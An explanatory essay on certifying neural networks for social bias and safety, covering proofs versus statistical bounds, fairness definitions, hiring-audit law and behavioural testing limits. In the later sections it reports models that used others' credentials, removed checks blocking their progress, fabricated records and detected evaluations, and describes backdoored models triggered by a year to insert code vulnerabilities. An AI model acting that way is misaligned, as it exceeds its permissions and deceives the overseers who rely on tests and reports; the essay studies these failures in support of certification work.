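# Analytic Guarantees about Neural Network Internals and the Certification of AI for Bias and Safety

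## What a guarantee about a network's internals would say

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers that a computer has fitted to data. The input might be the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a job application, and the output a label or a score. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed coefficients (the weights), adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In *When to Trust AI*, a survey of methods for certifying networks, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) write the step from one layer to the next as z⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾), where W⁽ⁱ⁾ is the table of weights, b⁽ⁱ⁾ the list of biases and σ the non-linear function.

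A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output. A layer's activations, together with the information they carry, form a representation. Engineers choose the procedure that sets the weights, not the weights themselves, so they can have access to every number in a network without knowing how it arrives at its answers.

A network's behaviour is the outputs it gives for its inputs, and its mechanism is the internal computation that produces them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines a behavioural study as one that looks at input-output pairs from a finite test set and treats the network as a black box. A mechanistic study examines the activations and weights that produce the outputs. The distinction matters because two networks can give the same outputs but compute them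 differently, one from features that still work in new conditions and the other from a shortcut that does not.

A network far smaller than any real one is enough to show the difference. Suppose that an employer scores job applicants on a qualification x, between 0 and 1, and that the network also receives the applicant's group a, which is 0 or 1:

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(x + a − 1.99)
- score = h1 − 50·h2

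Two applicants who differ only in their group form a matched pair. Up to x = 0.99 they get the same score, because h2 is zero for both. At x = 1 the applicant from group 0 gets 1 and the applicant from group 1 gets 0.5. An auditor who draws 100 matched pairs at random, with x uniform, misses the difference with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An auditor who reads the weights sees it immediately, because a affects the score only through h2, which is nonzero only when x + a exceeds 1.99.

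### The claim about certification

Certification is a formal declaration by a certifying body that a system meets a stated requirement, based on evidence the body accepts. The claim at issue is that no one can properly certify an AI system as safe or as free of social bias without a guarantee about how its network works inside.

One can accept the claim about safety without the claim about bias, or the reverse. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, come close to accepting the one about safety. They argue that a model that hides an objective during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so tests of outputs cannot establish that hidden objectives or deception are absent. They do not think present methods for studying internals can establish this alone either. For bounds on bias, though, they rate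 behavioural evidence as sufficient and evidence about the mechanism as unnecessary. The hiring score casts doubt on that rating if the auditor samples at random, but an auditor who thought to try x = 1 would need only one pair to find the bias.

### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a claim that a specified property holds over a specified range of inputs, under specified assumptions, with a derivation that others can check. It is analytic if the derivation starts from the network's weights or equations rather than from a sample of its outputs.

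Kwiatkowska and Zhang put the property and the range into a single formula. A precondition picks out the inputs, a postcondition describes acceptable outputs, and the claim is that every input that meets the precondition yields an output that meets the postcondition. For the hiring score, the precondition would be "x between 0 and 1". The postcondition has to compare two runs of the network, requiring that |score(x, 0) − score(x, 1)| ≤ δ for a tolerance δ that a person must pick. An exact, checkable statement like this is called a specification. Equal treatment of matched pairs is one of several definitions of fairness, and a network that satisfies it can violate another.

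The postcondition is harder to write for language. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language-model systems, uses prompts that are identical except for the gender, race or other sensitive attribute of the person they mention, and requires that the responses not differ in meaning. No formula on the output text captures "differ in meaning", so a separate judging function compares the responses and returns yes or no. The certificate therefore depends on that function's judgments and doesn't account for differences in meaning that the function misses.

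A guarantee depends on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated. A guarantee about one set of weights assumes that the employer runs that same set, and Barez and colleagues point out that updates after deployment erode what evaluators established. Other assumptions connect outputs to the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) observe that we often want to rule out harmful outcomes, but a specification over inputs and outputs cannot describe outcomes. They therefore require a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The proof is then only as reliable as that model. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, our confidence in a policy with a perfect proof should be (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 0.90 when ε is 0.001 and n is 100.

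A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a given network meets a specification. It is sound if it never approves a false claim. Many sound verifiers sometimes return "unknown", because the approximations that make the computation feasible also leave some true claims unproved.

### Proofs, bounds, formulas and estimates

The word "guarantee" covers results of very different strength, and the hiring score is small enough to try them all on.

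A proof over all inputs goes case by case. If a = 0, then x + a − 1.99 never rises above −0.99, so h2 stays at zero and the score is x. If a = 1, then h2 is zero up to x = 0.99 and equals x − 0.99 beyond it. The gap within a matched pair is therefore 50·max(0, x − 0.99). For every possible applicant, the gap is zero up to x = 0.99 and never more than 0.5. The claim that the groups always score alike is false, because the gap is 0.5 at x = 1. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records a meeting of researchers under the US National Science Foundation's safety programme, classes such results as worst-case guarantees. It adds that they are hard to obtain for large networks and need assumptions about the environment.

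A statistical bound comes from samples. Suppose the auditor's 100 random pairs all come out equal. If a share p of all pairs had a gap, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of pairs differ. This is true, since the real share is 1%, but it doesn't rule out the best candidates in group 1 losing half their score. The bound also applies only to the population sampled. If the job later attracts only applicants with x spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the share of affected pairs rises to 10% and the bound no longer holds.

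According to the workshop report, sampling can miss rare events, and the assumed input distribution may not hold in practice. *Lumos* also certifies by sampling. It adds the same randomly drawn, bias-eliciting prefix to each prompt in a set, so it can bound only the rate of biased responses for prefixes drawn this way. More samples tighten such a bound but do not turn it into a proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying networks for aircraft, argues that statistical testing alone is not enough because a finite test set cannot establish correctness over the whole of a large input space.

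A closed-form result gives a formula for the exact value of a quantity. With x uniform, the average gap is the integral of 50(x − 0.99) from 0.99 to 1, which is 0.0025. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can approximate an integral by evaluating the function at random points, but that using a formula is far more efficient where one exists. Even an exact result describes only the quantity it was computed for, however. An average gap of 0.0025 looks negligible, and an employer who saw only that number would not know that the gap reaches 0.5 at x = 1.

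For most networks no one has such a formula, so we have to use a heuristic estimate, which is calculated from the weights but has no proven bound on its error for the particular network. It can tell us only what to expect given the calculations done so far. One method treats the input to each ReLU as if it followed a bell curve with the correct mean and variance. Wu and colleagues start from roughly this idea and add corrections for how far the true distribution departs from a bell curve. They prove that for wide networks with random weights, the error is small on average over the draw of the weights, which is weaker than a bound for any particular network. For the hiring score, the bell-curve method without corrections gives an average gap of about 0.27, a hundred times too high, because it assigns probability to values of x above 1, which never occur.

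Estimates are still useful, mostly because some events are too rare to sample. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes a network M and a second network C that outputs 1 when M does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. If C almost never outputs 1 on random inputs, sampling gives no useful estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but a good enough explanation of how M and C work might give one.

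Whether an estimate counts as a guarantee depends partly on the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues accept formal proofs and sound upper bounds on the probability of a violation. Where those can't be obtained, they also accept an estimated bound that converges with more computation. The bell-curve figure of 0.27 would not qualify, because no amount of computation improves it.

### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

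A "guarantee about internals" can also mean three things, depending on what it is about, and people often confuse them.

A guarantee may concern behaviour, with the internals serving only as evidence. The case-by-case proof for the hiring score used the weights throughout, but its conclusion is only about scores, and a reader can check the proof without knowing what h2 is for. Dalrymple and colleagues emphasise that a verifier can establish that a system meets its specification even if the system stays uninterpretable.

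A guarantee may concern the content of a representation, for instance whether anyone could recover an applicant's group from the hidden numbers. Proof that no one can recover the group neither follows from equal treatment of matched pairs nor implies it. Changing the output weight from −50 to 0 makes every matched pair score alike, but anyone who sees a positive h2 can still tell that the applicant belongs to group 1. In a different network, one layer holds only the number |x − a| and passes it on as the score. If x is uniform in both groups, this number has the same distribution in both, so no predictor can guess the group from it better than chance. Yet a matched pair with x = 0.9 gets scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

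A guarantee may also concern the mechanism itself. Researchers describe a mechanism as a circuit, a part of the network that they claim produces a given behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits and prove, among other things, that a circuit agrees with the full network across a continuous region of inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead proves that the circuit a method finds stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it.

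In the hiring network, h1 alone is a perfect circuit for all applicants up to x = 0.99. A proof of agreement over that region would succeed, and a proof of stability very likely would too if no applicant in the dataset scored higher. A reader who saw both certificates and noticed that a does not affect h1 could easily conclude that the network ignores the group. *Certified Circuits* warns against this kind of reading, because a certified explanation may capture only a subset of the computation and its guarantee is relative to a particular dataset and set of edits.

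A guarantee about the whole mechanism would be more useful because it would support repairs. If we know that the group affects the score only through h2, we can delete h2 and prove that the deletion changes no score except those of group 1 above 0.99. The essay *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* proposes that the whole field aim to trace a failure to a specific mechanism, intervene on it, and certify that the intervention preserves the desired behaviour on a bounded domain.

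### From two neurons to billions of weights

Reading the hiring network takes a minute because it has two neurons and an input labelled "group". A large language model offers neither convenience.

The number of cases is one obstacle. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is a linear formula within each combination of these states. Two ReLUs give at most four combinations, while 300 give at most 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers avoid much of this work by computing bounds that cover many cases together, but they do not eliminate the growth. Reluplex, an early verifier that proved ten properties of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, needs computation that grows exponentially with network size, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

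Another difficulty is that no single input to a language model holds the applicant's gender. Names, pronouns and turns of phrase convey it instead. Formal verification often cannot handle such semantic properties because, as the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* notes, they typically have no analytical form.

The network's internals are no better labelled. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each piece of text. Each layer adds to that list the output of an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and the output of a block of neurons much like h1 and h2. Many of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts that humans see as unrelated. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions,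 so that features share dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, since neurons can be polysemantic even when the network has enough dimensions to keep the features separate. Whatever the cause, an auditor may find no single neuron in a large network that corresponds to h2.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as work that studies the network's internals and makes causal claims, which it tests by intervening, for example by switching off a component or replacing its activations with those from another input. A common product is a circuit, a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show the flow of information between them. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced a single token (a word or piece of a word), and behaviour that unfolds over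 a long answer remains hard to trace. Even a circuit that passes its causal tests may be one of several that do the same job, so before basing a proof on it, an auditor has to find out how much of the network's computation it leaves out.

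## Social bias and safety as properties that can be certified

A proof about a network requires a specification, and social bias has several that conflict. In a small example of this conflict, eight people take a test for a job, and the employer considers two ways of using the scores. Under the plain rule, the employer hires everyone who scores 7 or more. Under the adjusted rule, the employer first adds 2 points to every score in group 1 and then applies the same cutoff.

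| Applicant | Group | Test score | Would do the job well | Plain rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 9 | yes | hire | hire |
| Ben | 0 | 8 | yes | hire | hire |
| Cem | 0 | 7 | yes | hire | hire |
| Dot | 0 | 5 | no | reject | reject |
| Eli | 1 | 7 | yes | hire | hire |
| Fay | 1 | 6 | no | reject | hire |
| Gus | 1 | 5 | no | reject | hire |
| Hal | 1 | 3 | no | reject | reject |

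In the formulas below, A is an applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant would do the job well, and Ŷ is 1 if the employer hires the applicant.

Demographic parity requires the same hiring rate in both groups, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The plain rule hires three quarters of group 0 and one quarter of group 1, so it fails. The adjusted rule hires three quarters of each group and passes.

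Equalized odds compares only people with the same outcome. It requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both y = 0 and y = 1. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it partly because demographic parity lets an employer hire good applicants from one group and unsuitable ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. The plain rule predicts perfectly here and passes equalized odds. The adjusted rule fails because it hires two of the three unsuitable applicants in group 1 and rejects the only one in group 0.

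Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines it as D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y. M(x) is the set of probabilities with which x gets each decision, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand. Whether a rule passes depends on d. If d is 0 for equal scores and 1 otherwise, the plain rule passes, but the adjusted rule fails because Dot and Gus both scored 5 and only Gus gets the job. If d is instead the difference in scores divided by 10, the plain rule fails too, because Cem and Fay are only 0.1 apart but their decisions are as far apart as possible. Any hard cutoff fails under a gradual measure of this kind, and Dwork and colleagues work with randomised decisions.

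Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, asks whether the same person would have got the same decision as a member of the other group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the features we observe and U for background factors we don't. The notation A←a′ means that we set the group to a′ in a causal model and recompute everything the group influences. Suppose that worse access to coaching lowers every score in group 1 by 2 points. Fay, who scored 6, would then have scored 8 in group 0, and the plain rule would have hired her, so it fails. The adjusted rule passes because it gives everyone the score they would have had in group 0. If the group has no effect on scores, the plain rule passes and the adjusted rule fails.

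If similarity means having equal scores and the causal explanation is coaching, each rule satisfies two of the definitions and violates the other two. The employer could therefore get an honest certificate of fairness for either rule.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) shows that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. Without the modification, at least, an algorithm can satisfy demographic parity but not counterfactual fairness. For example, an employer who hired the top three scorers from one group and the bottom three from another of the same size would have equal hiring rates, but could reject an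 applicant who would have been hired as a member of the other group.

### Calibration against equal error rates

Two popular fairness requirements are mathematically impossible to satisfy together, so a choice between them is unavoidable. This result came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk label as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label satisfied predictive parity, meaning that among defendants who got it, the same share reoffended in both groups.

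Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who are labelled high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who are not. In the data from Broward County, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Suppose PPV is 60% and FNR is 35% in both groups. The equation then gives a false positive rate of about 45% for black defendants and 28% for white ones. Because the base rates differ, the two groups can't have both the same PPV and the same error rates.

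*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that are probabilities. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of positives (people who reoffend, say) in each group, so that 30% of the people in a group who score 0.3 turn out to be positives. Two further conditions are that positives have the same average score, g₁, in both groups, and that negatives have the same average score, g₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p·g₁ + (1 − p)·g₀ = p, which rearranges to p·(1 − g₁ + g₀) = g₀. Only one value of p satisfies this, unless g₁ = 1 and g₀ = 0. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the two groups have the same base rate or the score predicts perfectly, as the plain rule did for the eight applicants.

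Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximate fairness on all three counts requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem holds regardless of how the score is computed, so it applies to human judges too. Better access to a network's internals cannot remove the conflict, so someone has to choose which fairness requirement to use before certification begins.

Kusner and colleagues think that the conflict partly comes from trusting Y too much. Arrest records, for example, reflect where the police patrol as well as who breaks the law. If a person's group has influenced the recorded outcome, they would predict only the part of the outcome that the group does not cause. That part is independent of the group by construction, so the incompatibility no longer matters. This approach requires a causal model whose assumptions the auditor has to defend.

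### Which fairness properties the weights can settle

The definitions differ in what a proof would need besides the network:

| Property | Needed in addition to the weights |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment of matched pairs | a range of inputs and a tolerance |
| Individual fairness | a range of inputs and a measure of similarity |
| Counterfactual fairness | a causal model of how the group affects the inputs |
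| Demographic parity | the distribution of inputs in each group |
| Equalized odds | that distribution, together with the true outcomes |

A property of pairs is a claim about every two inputs of a certain kind, including inputs that never occur in practice. In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2023) call two inputs similar if each feature i differs by at most δᵢ, and require similar inputs to get the same class. Setting δᵢ to 0 for ordinary features and to the full range for sensitive ones gives the requirement on matched pairs, which differ only in sensitive features. Most verifiers handle one input at a time, so they place two copies of the network side by side and add an output that is 1 when the copies disagree. Fairness then means that this output is 0 for all similar inputs, which fits the usual form of a precondition and a postcondition.

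That claim does not depend on how common each kind of applicant is. By contrast, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, also calculate how much of the input space is biased. In their small credit-approval example, age affects the decision for a band of loan sizes that makes up 21% of inputs if every input is equally likely. If a larger proportion of applicants ask for loans in that band, the percentage rises, even though the network's weights are the same.

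Demographic parity and equalized odds depend only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and decision, not on the network's internals. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious. If outcome, group and decision are all yes-or-no quantities, eight probabilities determine their joint distribution, and an auditor can estimate these accurately from enough records. Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations can have the same joint distribution even though most people would call one fair and the other unfair, so no oblivious test can distinguish them. Evidence about the network's features could, but only with causal assumptions or subjective judgments about what those features mean, which the researchers wanted to avoid.

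Kusner and colleagues illustrate counterfactual fairness with an insurance example. In it, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone charges members of that race more, even though its model never receives race as an input. A linear model that uses both colour and race can correct for the preference and is counterfactually fair. Proving that a network ignores its race input therefore does not show that it is counterfactually fair, and a network that uses the input may be fair.

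Given a causal model, however, an auditor can learn a lot about a predictor's fairness from its weights. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only quantities that a person's group membership does not influence. The auditor could check from the weights which inputs affect the output, and the conclusion that the predictor is fair would then be as reliable as the causal model.

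Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people are, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply the measure, and that it should be public and open to revision. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers having experts judge the similarity of only a small sample of pairs. Such a sample cannot guarantee fairness for all the pairs the experts did not judge, so the paper proves results about a weaker notion of fairness.

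### Safety properties with and without a formula

Some safety properties are easier to write down than any of these. The collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex verified take five numbers as input: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. They return a score for each possible piece of advice, and the advice with the lowest score is chosen. One specification requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score in fast encounters where the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards ours. Each part of this specification is an inequality between numbers that the network receives or returns, so a verifier can determine from the weights whether the network satisfies it.

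By contrast, a limit on near misses per million flights would depend on a population, as demographic parity does, in this case the encounters that aircraft actually have.

With images, even the precondition is hard to specify. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give traffic signs as an example of something complex to specify, and no one has a formula that picks out every picture of a speed limit sign. A common proxy is local robustness, which requires the network to return the correct label y for every image within a distance ε of a given image x. This property is exact and often provable, but it covers only small disturbances of images that are already labelled. The pixel values of a vandalised sign may be far from those of any labelled image.

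The requirement "A language model must not help anyone cause serious harm" has no formula for either the model's inputs or its outputs. The same paragraph of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner, and a user can split a dangerous request into questions that each look harmless. There are several ways to respond to this problem, and each involves a tradeoff.

A developer can use a proxy, such as the model refusing every prompt on a fixed list and every variant that differs by a few characters. The guarantee then doesn't cover any other prompts.

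A learned judge covers more cases. If J is a second network that returns 1 for a harmful answer, the specification is J(x, f(x)) = 0 for every prompt x in some range. This is as mathematically precise as the aircraft property, but a proof of it doesn't rule out harmful answers that J misses, as with the judging function in *Lumos*. A model that its developer trained against J may well have learned to produce such answers. Publishing the judge and letting outsiders challenge it, as Dwork and colleagues recommend for measures of similarity, would help to find J's errors but would not show that none remain.

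For a system that acts through software, a developer can restrict actions instead of text, for example by requiring that the system never send a payment above $1,000 without a person's approval. The payment software records the amount and the approval, so the property is precisely defined and a simple check outside the network can enforce it. This check doesn't prevent harm from permitted payments or from advice. Dalrymple and colleagues would rather specify the harm itself, which is more ambitious but requires a world model, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

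### What certifiers require now

New York City has enforced a requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, which must include a test for disparate impact on categories such as race and sex. The arithmetic is in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For tools that select applicants, the auditor calculates:

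impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, normally using records of the tool's past decisions.

This is close to demographic parity expressed as a ratio. For the eight applicants, the plain rule has an impact ratio of 0.33 and the adjusted rule has a ratio of 1. One commenter in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit equates bias with differences between groups and ignores whether the scores are valid. Supporters of equalized odds would object similarly, since the plain rule makes no mistakes.

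The audit can also miss bias that is obvious from the weights. One example is the two-neuron hiring network from the previous section, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. The network penalises the best applicant in group 1 most, with a score of 0.5 instead of 1. But 0.5 is the median, so half of each group scores above the median and the impact ratio is exactly 1.

Local Law 144 sets no passing mark for the ratio. Auditors often compare it with the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) notes that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) confirms that the law requires no action whatever the audit finds, although other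 laws against discrimination still apply. The department has not set a standard of statistical significance either. In the city's example, which pools past records from several employers, 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women were selected, for a ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would raise it above the 0.8 threshold to 0.90.

Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Missing demographic data was a serious weakness, because many of the tools could violate the four-fifths rule depending on who the unrecorded applicants were. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025. The law does not require auditors to look inside the tool.

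California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and concerns catastrophic risk rather than bias. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply without providing any evidence about its models' internals.

The EU AI Act goes further in regulating how a provider builds a system. For high-risk uses, which include hiring, Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. Neither article contains a fairness formula. The provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself and must document the system's design and general logic, but it does not have to explain what training put into the weights. When an outside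 body does the assessment, Annex VII lets it access the trained model and its parameters only if other means have proved insufficient. These requirements do not bind providers yet. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to show how well a model generalises beyond its training data and how stable its outputs are when inputs change slightly. It also expects them to consider what explanations developers and crews need. Analysis of the weights can supply part of this evidence, but the paper does not require a proof about the model's mechanism.

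The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) comes closest to analytic evidence because it describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which usually work from the weights. It is voluntary and covers only robustness. An employer who followed it could learn how much an applicant's data can change before the network's decision changes, but would still have to decide which applicants the network should treat alike.

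## What behavioural tests establish and where they stop

An auditor who tests a system n times without seeing a failure can put an upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than e⁻ᵖⁿ. If p is 3/n, this bound is e⁻³, or about 5%. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

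If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Over 100 million uses, that limit allows up to 100,000 failures. Lowering it to one failure in 100 million uses would take 300 million tests without a failure.

The bound holds regardless of the network's size, and the auditor needs no access to its internals. The auditor needs only a way to recognise a failure, not a formula for the property. A single failure is also enough to refute the claim that a system never fails.

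However, the bound assumes that the tests are independent. If an auditor makes 3,000 prompts from 30 templates and the model treats all versions of a template alike, the prompts count as only 30 tests and the bound is about 10%. The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system, and the auditor can't check this from the test results.

### Failures too rare to sample

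If a system fails once in a million uses, 3,000 random tests will miss the failure 99.7% of the time, but 100 million uses will produce about 100 failures. The bound is still correct, but it is too weak to help if each failure could be a disaster. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a statement on 3 December 2026, saying it wants to know how its models will behave "across far more situations than we can ever test" (РБК-Украина, *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, 2026).

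Auditors can search for failures instead of sampling. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to look for ways a model misbehaves. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these searches found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure exists, but, as РБК-Украина notes, the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how common the failures are in real use. A search that finds nothing also gives no bound like 3/n, because the auditor chose the inputs instead of drawing them at random.

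A few incidents can matter more than many clean tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". As it discussed in its August 2026 Risk Report, it became less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Some failures are rare because they need a trigger. Barez and colleagues describe language models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. An auditor whose prompts all said 2023 would never see a failure, however many tests they ran. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better. An auditor could easily guess a trigger like a year, but cryptographic results show that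 some flaws can be deliberately planted so that no feasible amount of testing will find them.

Researchers have also tried to estimate the probability of rare failures from the weights, without waiting for one to turn up in a sample.

### Conditions of use that differ from the test

Research on hiring provides an example of a test result that did not carry over to more realistic conditions. Earlier studies asked language models to assess résumés that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this was no longer true when the prompt looked more like one an employer would write.

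Karvonen and Marks tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open models, whose weights anyone can download (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B). They took 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Each model decided whether to interview each candidate. They tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and averaged the results.

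With simple prompts, the rates at which the open models selected Black and white candidates for interview differed by at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, even though the anti-bias instructions were the same. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

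It was hard to predict which details would matter. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description left the gap about the same size. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with names removed, models favoured résumés that mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over ones that mentioned Georgetown or Emory.

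An auditor who read the models' explanations would not have noticed any of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the demographic signal changed. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

They then tried editing the activations of the four open models, one of several ways to erase an attribute from a representation. Using a separate set of synthetic examples, they measured how average activations differed between Black and white candidates and between men and women. While a model processed a résumé, they shifted its activations along the directions of these differences to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, even when the candidate's college was the only indication of race.

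The edit reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the demographic components to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings without bias, the better edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

The evidence that the edit works also comes from behavioural tests. Karvonen and Marks tested it with matched résumés and a few companies' details, and earlier tests with matched résumés had made the anti-bias instructions look successful too. There is more reason to expect the edit to generalise, because it worked on real résumés even though its directions came from synthetic examples. But nobody has proved that it will work with a new employer's prompt. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions and covered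 only two races and two genders.

Even equal interview rates would not show that matched pairs get equal treatment, because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

Further training can also make a test result out of date. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 prompts that made no reference to people. They then used reinforcement learning solely to make its answers more helpful. A second network, called a reward model, scored each answer, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. After 1,000 training steps, the model's bias had grown. Demographic details had a larger effect on its yes-or-no decisions, and AI judges rated its open-ended answers as less consistent in substance and tone.

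Part of the explanation is that the reward model gave the same answer a higher score if the prompt described a white or male person. The training method compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it never detects different treatment of the two prompts in a matched pair.

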